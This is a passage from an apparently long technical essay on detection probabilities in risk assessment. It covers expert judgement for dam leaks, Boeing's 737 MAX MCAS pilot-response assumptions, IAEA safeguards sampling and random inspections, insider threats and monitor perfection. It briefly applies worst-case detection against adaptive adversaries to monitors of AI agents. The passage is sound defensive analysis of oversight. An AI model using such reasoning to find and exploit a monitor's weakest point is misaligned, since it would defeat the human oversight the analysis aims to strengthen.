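This difference could change a risk assessment considerably. Suppose an owner needs two weeks to lower the reservoir after detecting a leak. If the experts' failure times follow a lognormal distribution, the median is about 11 days and the owner would be too late at about 58 per cent of dams, compared with at most 25 per cent of cases according to the questionnaire. Neither figure includes the chance of not noticing the leak, which would raise both.

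Brown and Aspinall call the two sets of results broadly consistent, but this is hard to accept for the time to failure. The questionnaire figures are also opinions, so they do not prove the experts wrong. They also cover near misses, which probably include too many slow cases, since a dam that fails within hours is less likely to become a near miss. An owner who had seen only one of the two results would not know how uncertain the number was.

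### What the 2020 review recommended

After the spillway of California's Oroville Dam was damaged in 2017, Congress ordered an independent review of how the Bureau, the Corps and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission assess dam risk. *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020) found the overall direction of the agencies' programmes sound but recommended several changes to how the agencies use judgement.

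They wanted the agencies to replace subjective probabilities with failure rates from historical data where possible, but acknowledged that the databases are sometimes inadequate. They also called for practical guidelines to make experts' estimates more credible, and for programmes to analyse past incidents and correct estimated probabilities accordingly. Useful records for the intervention branch would include who noticed each leak, how far the erosion had gone and how long the response took, because a count of breaches alone cannot distinguish leaks stopped by intervention from those that would have stopped anyway.

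France and colleagues also asked for better treatment of dependence, including dependence among the uncertainties in different probabilities. This matters when one team estimates every branch, because the estimates may share a bias. If the team is too optimistic by a factor of two on each of five branches, the final result is too low by a factor of 32, and narrowing the range on each branch would not correct the error.

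### When the number changes with the expert

Hartford, a principal engineering scientist at the Canadian power company BC Hydro, makes a more basic objection in *An owner's view of assessing and managing internal erosion risk*. He points out that in Bayesian reasoning a probability should change when the information changes, but complains that in risk analysis, "The probability changes when the 'expert' changes!" An owner could then lower the calculated risk by hiring a different team, without changing the dam.

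Brown and Aspinall's exercise gives this objection some support. In one example, the pooled estimate changed most at the second workshop, after more discussion and after new experts had joined. Those changes may have improved the estimate, but agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right, particularly after the organisers have invited people with extreme answers to reconsider.

The usual defence of expert judgement is that a recorded judgement can at least be challenged. The Bureau of Reclamation says numerical estimates should not be the sole basis for a decision and that the reasons behind them matter as much as the numbers. It requires the team to set out its evidence and uncertainty in a safety case, which an independent group then reviews.

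The analysts published the probability of each branch in the Salton Sea trees, so readers can find arithmetic errors. In the tree for erosion beneath the sand dam, the chances that intervention fails and succeeds are 40 and 50 per cent, which do not total 100. The final result matches the one obtained by rescaling them to 44 and 56 per cent. In another tree, the chances are 70 and 50 per cent, and the result implies that the 70 was rescaled to 58, which lowers the calculated risk by a sixth. But the trees include no reasons for the ranges, so a reader who thinks 0.2 to 0.9 is wrong cannot examine the reasoning behind it.

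Reviewers can therefore catch inconsistent numbers and poor reasoning, but they cannot show that a well-argued estimate is correct. Giving a second team the same evidence without the first team's answer would at least measure how much the estimate depends on who makes it. If one team puts the chance of failed intervention at 0.05 and the other at 0.5, the owner should check whether the dam is acceptable at 0.5 before relying on either estimate.

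Hartford accepts that nobody can eliminate subjectivity and still sees an important role for judgement, but he wants it to rest on physical models of erosion and good data. His presentation includes a blind test on a dam built to leak and fitted with electrical sensors. Such tests could eventually replace some of the judgement about instruments, but the chance that a passer-by notices muddy water and phones the owner would still be an estimate.

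## Assuming that people will notice and respond

A dam team that relies on someone noticing muddy water has to estimate how often nobody will notice it. Aircraft manufacturers could skip this estimate for certain faults, because guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let them assume that trained pilots would recognise those faults and correct them in time. This assumption sets the detection probability, p, to 1 and treats the response as certain too.

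Boeing made this assumption for the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous model's and are mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), the engines tend to push it higher still and make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

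Each plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. To stop it for good, they had to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and adjusting the stabiliser by hand. MCAS therefore relied on the pilots both to monitor it and to shut it off.

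### How the assumption lowered the severity

Manufacturers classify possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later examined the reasoning behind this classification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which lists four assumptions. The first was that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way. The others were that this would not take exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing made these assumptions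 for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

The risk formula f × (1 − p) × C makes a doubtful value of p visible, but Boeing built the pilots' response into the severity, C. It therefore treated a failure that could destroy the plane if nobody responded as one that would make the crew busier, and later calculations started from that milder outcome.

The lower hazard class was also not severe enough to require a second sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA but quotes many internal documents. It cites an FAA principle, from guidance for smaller aircraft, that no single component's failure should cause a catastrophic condition. A catastrophic rating would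 have made it hard to justify relying on one sensor.

The committee also reports that FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure. A review panel of the FAA and nine foreign regulators found no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times. The panel noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

### What the simulator sessions left out

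Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in an engineering simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

However, besides triggering MCAS, a faulty sensor can set off a stall warning and make the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The NTSB compared the tests with the two flights that crashed and with an earlier flight of the first plane, which landed safely.

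| Signal to the pilots | Boeing's simulator tests | All three flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser wheel in the cockpit turns | Yes | Yes |
| Control column becomes heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Nose moves down | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shakes to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

The simulator sessions tested whether pilots could stop a moving stabiliser when nothing else seemed wrong. On the real flights, the extra alerts made it more obvious that something had failed but harder to tell what, and pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

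When there is a deadline, even a moderate delay can greatly increase the number of late responses. As an illustration, suppose pilots' response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 seconds, and about 3 per cent of pilots take more than 10 seconds. If extra alerts double every response time, about 33 per cent take more than 10 seconds. A test with only one alert could therefore support a value of p that is much too high for the real failure.

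The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes an email from December 2015 in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. According to the notes of a meeting in June 2016, the participants accepted that a false high reading could activate MCAS. But they reasoned that other systems, such as the stall warning, would also react and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They treated these other warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS, and decided against a redesign.

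In a review after the first crash, Boeing said it had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had decided, using engineering judgement, not to analyse it. Its engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke FAA rules.

### The pilot who took more than 10 seconds

Boeing had evidence as early as 2012 that a slow response could be disastrous. That November, an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot keeps tightening. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches and found the condition "catastrophic".

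The engineer asked whether to rate the failure as hazardous, assuming that trained pilots would react quickly enough, or as catastrophic, assuming that some would not. Boeing chose hazardous for this manoeuvre. It repeated the 10-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA.

Michael Teal, the plane's former chief project engineer, told the committee that he learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview in 2020, but had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. That is a fair point about the hazard, but the finding was about how long pilots had to intervene, and one of Boeing's test pilots had taken too long.

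The test is limited evidence. It involved a tight turn, whereas the "major" classification applied to normal flight, and it came before Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often crews would respond slowly. But responding in 10 seconds instead of 4 had changed the outcome from hazardous to catastrophic, so Boeing had good reason to time more crews.

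### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

According to the NTSB, the fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the control column began to shake during take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered this and several more movements before recognising the pattern. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the power, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

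A different crew flew the same plane on 29 October 2018 and encountered the same fault. They countered the first movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but towards the end they no longer did so fully, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

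As in the Marshall oil spill, detection alone was not enough. The second crew noticed the nose-down movements and responded to them more than 20 times, but did not shut off the motor.

### The FAA's estimate of 1 crew in 100

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling 737 MAX pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if they saw certain signs. It listed nine but did not mention MCAS, which most of the pilots had never heard of. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the long list did not help pilots diagnose the MCAS fault, and that the cues differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

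On 3 December, FAA analysts estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged with the directive in force, assuming that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, described this at a hearing as 99 crews in 100 reacting successfully within 10 seconds. His statement is in the committee's published record of the hearing, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

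Even with this assumption, the analysts projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's lifetime, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure confirms in its final report. They expected 4,800 planes and a 30-year lifetime, which works out to about one crash every two years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

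A rough calculation shows how much depended on the 1 in 100. Suppose the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail. Spreading 15 crashes evenly over 4,800 planes and 30 years then gives an approximate risk for 400 planes flying for the seven months until July:

| Share of crews who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Expected crashes in seven months |
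|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

At 1 in 100, the chance of another crash before the fix would be roughly 2 per cent. This may help explain why the FAA thought the planes could keep flying, although it is still a considerable risk for an airliner carrying well over a hundred people. At 1 in 2, another crash would be more likely than not.

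The available evidence did not favour the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2 per cent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, because investigators looked at these flights only after a crash, and neither crew had seen the directive. But the FAA would have needed evidence that the directive made crews much more reliable, such as trials with airline pilots, and there is none in the committee's report.

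Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. Any regulator that certifies an airliner has to rely on its pilots to some extent. But safety also depends on how often they do what the design requires, and the projection of 15 crashes suggests that even 99 per cent of the time was not enough.

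### The second crash and the NTSB's recommendations

Shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off on 10 March 2019, one of its sensors began reading too high, about 59 degrees above the other. The captain partly countered the first MCAS movement and fully countered the second, but the nose was still trimmed too low. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the directive required.

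This stopped MCAS but left the pilots pulling hard on the column to stay level. According to the flight data, someone seems to have turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact. The crew briefly tried twice to raise the nose electrically, but five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again, and the plane dived, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had chosen the right procedure, but the plane was already badly out of trim, which an assessment would have missed if it recorded only whether they used the switches.

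The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and never matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. It also concluded that manufacturers needed a standard way to test assumptions about pilots' responses, and that aircraft should show more clearly which action matters most. It made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

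| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Require Boeing to consider all possible alerts in its 737 MAX assessments, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified transport aircraft |
| A-19-12 | Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to consider a similar review |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
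| A-19-14 | Add these methods to regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions already allowed |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that make failure warnings clearer and put them in order of priority |
| A-19-16 | Require these tools on transport aircraft |

The NTSB (2019) says in its covering letter that the FAA's guidance contained the faulty assumptions, so the problem went beyond Boeing. It also dated back to at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design.

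The FAA accepted part of the criticism. In written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said that the expected response times came from "industry-wide assumptions" and had not allowed for the full range of pilot experience worldwide. It was re-evaluating these assumptions for other aircraft awaiting certification.

### A design that gives pilots more time

By the time the FAA (2020) cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it had adopted a stricter requirement. Under this requirement, safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

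Boeing changed the software to meet this requirement. MCAS now compares both sensors and ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the three flights were about 20, 20 and 59 degrees, so this check would have blocked MCAS each time. The check would not help if both sensors gave the same wrong reading, for instance because of a common-cause failure. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, and allowed it only one movement each time the angle of attack rises. With these limits, the pilots should still be able to control the plane with the column alone.

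The new requirement also led Boeing and the FAA to find a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would have required prompt action by the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the plane's two flight control computers and stops false commands.

Boeing and the FAA also changed how they tested pilots' responses. They assessed the new software, alerts and checklists together in a simulator, using crews from Boeing and from airlines that fly the 737 MAX. They chose the airline pilots to represent the range of people who would fly the plane. The FAA concluded that no failure of the revised system required exceptional skill or immediate action. This claim is much easier to defend than the original one, because it can still be true if a crew takes 20 seconds to identify the problem.

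### How to test an assumed response

To test whether people will respond in time, an assessor should simulate the original fault and let every alarm and false reading follow from it. Boeing simulated only the effect it expected pilots to correct, so the pilots did not have to diagnose the fault. The participants should resemble the people who will do the job and should not know which fault is coming. The assessor should time them until they complete the correct action, including any time they spend on the wrong checklist.

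As with crack inspections, 299 independent crews would all have to succeed to show a success rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Crews would probably be more alert in a simulator than on a routine flight. The same kind of trial could test people who review alerts about AI agents, if it includes the other alerts that would normally take up their attention.

Few manufacturers could afford a trial of that size for every failure. They can reduce the need for one by giving people more time to respond, as Boeing did when it revised MCAS. If the design can't allow more time, the assessor should rate the severity again, assuming that nobody responds. For MCAS, that would have given a catastrophic rating from the start, and Boeing would have had to justify using a single sensor.

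## Detection when the watched party can adapt

Cracks, leaks and faulty sensors occur whether or not a monitor is likely to notice them, but a thief can study the guards first and choose a place and time where they will probably miss him. A detection probability, p, measured on such faults doesn't apply to him, because some of them occur in well-watched places, which he would avoid.

### Average and worst-case detection

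Suppose a monitor covers ten areas that are equally prone to accidents. It detects 99 per cent of events in nine of them and 50 per cent in the tenth. The average p for accidents is 0.94. But p is 0.50 for someone who knows about the tenth area and acts there, so the miss probability is more than eight times the average for accidents.

A high average detection rate is weak evidence about a monitor's worst case, and testing the monitor on more ordinary events would not strengthen it. Even a test with no misses is no evidence about events that someone has picked because the monitor tends to miss them, since the test did not represent those events.

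Analysts who assess security at nuclear sites account for an intruder's ability to adapt by rating the whole site by its weakest point. International nuclear inspectors make some of their checks random so that nobody can predict which items or days they will skip.

### Targets for nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons, through checks known as safeguards. In most of the assessments described so far, analysts estimated p for a monitor that already existed or that they had designed. The IAEA instead chooses p first, then works out how much inspection is needed to reach it.

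The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives three common levels for this choice: 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 0.9 (high). The IAEA's 2001 edition had only the low and high levels. The event to detect is the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The 2001 edition also set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden loss, which can be compared with the 2022 estimates of how long it would take to turn the material into metal weapon components:

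| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time (2022) | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors could meet the one-month goal for plutonium metal and still be too late to prevent its conversion. The conversion times are deliberately cautious because they assume all the necessary factories already exist and have been tested. They also exclude transport and final assembly, which would give inspectors somewhat more time.

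The IAEA now writes a separate plan for each state, with its own targets, and keeps these plans internal. Outsiders can therefore see which levels are available but not which one applies to a given plant.

### The price of few false alarms

A false alarm in safeguards can mean wrongly suspecting a state of losing nuclear material, so the IAEA keeps the probability of one small. Its 2001 glossary put it at 5 per cent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example.

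This limits p wherever inspectors rely on measurement. Plants that handle powders and liquids never balance their books exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the inspectors test for a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium:

| Standard deviation of the balance | p with 1% false alarms | p with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.95 | 0.99 |
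| 4 kg | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 8 kg | 0.09 | 0.26 |

A large plant tends to have a larger error in kilograms than a small one, even if its instruments are just as good. The IAEA acknowledges that detection by this test can be poor at large plants, which is one reason inspectors also check individual items.

### Checking some of the containers

Suppose a store has 100 sealed containers, each declared to hold 2 kilograms of plutonium. Someone would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kilograms. If inspectors check 44 containers at random, the chance that they miss the first of the four is 56/100. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the second is 55/99, then 54/98 for the third and 53/97 for the fourth. Multiplying these gives a 0.094 chance of missing all four, so the chance of selecting at least one is about 0.91.

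The general formula for checking n of N items, of which r are false, is:

p = 1 − [(N − r)/N × (N − r − 1)/(N − 1) × … ], with n terms in the product

Counting by checks, as here, or by false containers, as in the example, gives the same answer. To plan an inspection, the IAEA uses an approximation that gives n directly:

n = N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)), rounded up

*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* compares this formula with an exact calculation and finds that it asks for at most three more checks than necessary. For a store of 100 containers, it gives:

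| Plutonium in each container | Containers needed for 8 kg | Checks for p = 0.2 | Checks for p = 0.5 | Checks for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 6 | 16 | 44 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 3 | 9 | 26 |

If the inspectors choose containers at random and nobody learns their choice beforehand, the probability of detection is the same whichever four containers someone empties. It depends on the inspectors' draw, so it holds even against a careful planner.

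Perfect detection would require checking 97 of the 100 containers, since any smaller sample could miss all four false ones. That is more than twice as many as a detection probability of 0.9 requires, and detection is certain only if inspectors recognise every false container they measure.

The IAEA calls the chance that a measurement recognises a defect the identification probability, and warns that the overall detection probability, p, can fall short of its target when measurements miss defects. If each measurement of an emptied container has an independent 80 per cent chance of exposing it, 44 checks give a p of 0.83, compared with 0.91 if measurements never miss. At 50 per cent, p is 0.63. A small loss is harder to measure than an empty container, so the IAEA divides the sample among methods suited to large, partial and slight losses.

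The formula also assumes that every container holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when amounts vary and the operator takes material from as few containers as possible. In the example, if three containers together held 8 kilograms, the same 44 checks would select at least one of them with probability 0.83. Researchers from the IAEA and US laboratories have since built a simulation, described in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, to estimate the detection probabilities that inspections actually achieve, which may fall short of the 0.9 target.

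### Inspecting on unpredictable days

Random timing works in a similar way. Suppose a forbidden activity leaves evidence for ten days, inspectors come about 12 times a year, and they always recognise the evidence if they arrive in time.

| Schedule | p if the activity starts on a random day | p if someone plans around the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, evenly spaced dates | 0.33 | 0 |
| The same chance of a visit every day | 0.28 | 0.28 |

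The fixed schedule is slightly better at catching accidents, because its visits never bunch together, but it is useless against someone who knows the dates. The random schedule performs slightly worse on average but much better in the worst case.

The chance of a visit must stay the same after each inspection. If the rule were exactly 12 visits a year, the days after the twelfth would be free of inspections. Reaching a p of 0.9 in this example would take about 75 visits a year, but fewer if the evidence lasted longer. If it lasted 60 days, 12 random visits a year would give a p of about 0.87.

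Safeguards agreements allow the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice. At some fuel factories, operators submit their records electronically in near real time, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. Operators therefore have to commit to a record before they know whether anyone will check it. The IAEA says this approach provides 100 per cent verification coverage of transfers within a country. That figure is best read as the share of transfers open to a random check, so some false records could still go undetected.

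### Detection that leaves time to respond

Guards at a nuclear site have minutes to act, while safeguards inspectors may have weeks. The IAEA's handbook on physical protection, the guarding of nuclear sites against theft and sabotage, therefore counts detection only if it leaves the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder. The last point at which detection leaves enough time is called the critical detection point.

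Analysts give each layer of protection a detection probability and multiply the miss probabilities of the layers that count. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of interruption. With illustrative figures for three layers:

| Layer | Detection probability | Time the intruder still needs | Counts if guards take 6 minutes | Counts if guards take 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.80 | 12 minutes | Yes | Yes |
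| Building door | 0.90 | 7 minutes | Yes | No |
| Inner room | 0.95 | 2 minutes | No | No |

Counting all three layers would give a probability of interruption of 0.999. With a six-minute response the probability is 0.98, and with an eight-minute response it is 0.80. The extra two minutes make failure ten times as likely, even though the sensors work equally well. The best sensor contributes nothing in either case because it detects too late for the response to arrive in time. Multiplying the layers' miss probabilities also requires that they miss independently, as with any pair of monitors.

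To calculate overall effectiveness, analysts multiply the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then stop the intruder. If the second probability is 0.9, the overall effectiveness with a six-minute response is 0.88.

The handbook treats performance tests as the most important evidence for these numbers. For example, a regulator may require a fence sensor to detect a person with at least a stated probability and level of confidence, whether the person is walking, running or crawling. Owners can keep the results in a library to justify later assumptions, and they can time each shift of guards separately. In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a Sandia training course, Matter (2007) describes software that comes with typical values for sensors and barriers, but insists that analysts replace them with values from their own site. This is firmer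 advice than the HyRAM+ manual gives about its default of 0.9.

### Rating a site by its weakest path

An intruder can usually choose between several routes. The handbook's example has two ways through the outer boundary and four into the building, which makes eight paths. Suppose all the sensors are early enough to count. The sensors at the gate detect 90 per cent of intruders, and those on the fence detect 70 per cent. At the building, the sensors on both doors and one wall detect 90 per cent, and those on the other wall detect 50 per cent.

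The probability of interruption averages 0.96 over the eight paths. It is 1 − (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.85, on the path over the fence and through the weaker wall. Analysts rate the site at 0.85 because they assume that the intruder may take that path.

This changes which improvements are worth making. Raising the detection probability at one door from 0.90 to 0.99 improves the average slightly but leaves the rating at 0.85, while raising it at the weaker wall from 0.50 to 0.90 lifts the rating to 0.97.

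The lowest value is the lowest only among the paths analysts thought of and tested. The handbook warns that a site sometimes does worse against attacks that looked easy to repel than against attacks that looked hard. It recommends testing a range of scenarios, since the one experts consider the worst may not be.

### Why insiders cancel some of the credit

An insider is someone with authorised access to a site or its sensitive information, such as an employee, a contractor or a visiting inspector. According to the IAEA's *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020), insiders have an advantage because their access, authority and knowledge let them choose the most vulnerable target and the best time to act.

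Analysts can't assume that the probabilities of detecting an outsider also apply to an insider. A fence sensor and a door alarm detect unauthorised entry, so an employee who enters with a valid pass triggers neither. The analyst should therefore set p to zero for those layers. In the three-layer example, only the inner room's sensor can still detect the employee. It does so too late for guards who need six minutes to respond, so the probability of interruption falls from 0.98 to 0.

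The site then needs protection that also covers authorised people, such as a rule that nobody enters an inner area alone. How much credit the assessment should withdraw depends on the insider's job. A cleaner may be able to get through the door but have no influence over the guards, while a manager who rarely visits may be able to give them orders. A single calculation for all insiders would hide these differences.

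An insider may also spread a theft over months. A detection probability measured on one large, sudden loss does not apply to a slow one, so the IAEA has evaluators consider protracted theft separately.

Detection probabilities for insiders tend to have weaker support. The handbook lets analysts estimate effectiveness through expert opinion, discussion exercises or path analysis with test data. Expert opinion has the same weaknesses here as it does for dams, and the experts must also imagine what a knowledgeable colleague would do.

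### Attack rates and conditional claims

Some regulators doubt that risk calculations can deal with deliberate acts. *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) quotes the NRC's safety goal policy from the 1980s, which excluded sabotage and theft because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". The NRC relied on fixed security requirements instead.

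The objection is strongest for the frequency of attacks, f. Attackers can respond to better detection by going elsewhere, whereas a valve breaks at much the same rate whichever leak detector its owner buys. Suppose two similar sites each receive half of all attempts and miss 10 per cent of those. If one site cuts its miss probability to 1 per cent, the formula f × (1 − p) × C, with f unchanged, gives 45 per cent less undetected harm across both sites. But if every attacker moves to the other site, total undetected harm does not fall.

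A history without attacks doesn't establish how often to expect them either. The IAEA's handbook cautions that the absence of attacks doesn't prove that a site's defences have deterred them. Attackers may not have tried yet.

The detection probability is also less stable than a failure rate, since it can drop as soon as someone learns where the monitor is weak. But, as with accidental faults, estimating it doesn't require knowing f. The 2001 glossary defines detection probability as the chance of detection if a diversion of a given amount has occurred. Analysts of physical protection likewise assume an attempt by an adversary with stated capabilities. Both claim that if such an attempt occurs, the chance of detecting it is at least p.

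Such a claim is still useful when nobody can estimate how often attempts will occur, because an owner can test it, use it to compare two designs and set a minimum for it. Smith and colleagues themselves extend risk methods to security instead of abandoning them. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to distrust an estimate of the yearly risk of sabotage than to reject a detection probability.

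The words "of this kind" need as much evidence as the detection probability p. They should specify what the adversary knows, what access he has and how long the monitor has to act, and p should be the lowest value found within those limits. The same applies to claims about monitors of AI agents. If an insider gains new access or the guards move further away, the owner has to test the claim again.

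The owner also can't make up for a modest detection probability by arguing that attempts are rare. At a detection probability of 0.9, one attempt in ten goes undetected. If a single success would be catastrophic, the site needs a higher detection probability or a barrier that works without detection.

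## Confidence that a monitor has no faults at all

An intruder cannot find a weak spot in a monitor that has none. Trials alone cannot show that a monitor has no faults, but engineers may have other reasons to think that a small, simple device has none. Researchers, mostly at City University in London, have worked out how to express that confidence as a probability and use it in a risk calculation.

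Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however much use it gets. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may themselves be wrong. A perfect monitor in this sense never misses an event it is meant to detect, so a monitor that misses one event in a million is very reliable but imperfect.

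The difference grows with use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, work out what an owner needs to know to be 99 per cent confident that a safety system will never fail in its lifetime:

| Demands in the system's lifetime | Probability of failure on demand needed | Probability of perfection that would also be enough |
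|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.99 |

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect" and ask how likely it is to be perfect. That probability can be an assessor's degree of belief or a frequency, meaning the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams might write for the same task, using the same methods and checks.

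### From perfection to the chance of failure

A system is either perfect or imperfect, so its chance of failing on a randomly chosen demand has two parts:

P(fails) = P(perfect) × P(fails if perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

A perfect system never fails, so the first part is zero. This leaves:

P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

An assessor might be 95 per cent confident that a monitor is perfect and think that it would miss 1 per cent of events otherwise. The probability of missing the next event is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. An ordinary detector that misses 5 events in 10,000 has the same miss probability, but it has less than a 1 per cent chance of catching 10,000 events in a row, while the possibly perfect monitor has a 95 per cent chance. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the possibly perfect monitor would miss about 100 of the 10,000. An owner who could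 not survive a single miss should prefer the possibly perfect monitor.

Rushby points out in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that the formula could also reduce the testing needed. Nuclear companies test protection software until they can claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which in effect assumes that the software is certain to be imperfect. If analysis of the program could justify a 0.1 chance of imperfection, the tests would need to support a failure probability of only 1 in 1,000. Testing alone would take 114,000 years to support the strictest aircraft requirement, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

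### A complex system with a simple one beside it

The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software. The secondary one does much less and needs no software. Both must fail for the reactor to keep running when it should shut down.

The owners originally needed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the primary system. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim. Littlewood's involvement in that assessment led to the two-channel theory.

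Two systems that share no parts can still fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, because some demands are harder than others. If 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others, each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are unrelated, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of 1 in 1,000,000. Experiments with programs written by separate teams have confirmed that such programs cannot be assumed to fail independently.

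Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by multiplying a different pair of numbers. Let A be the complex system and B the simple one that may be perfect. There are four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
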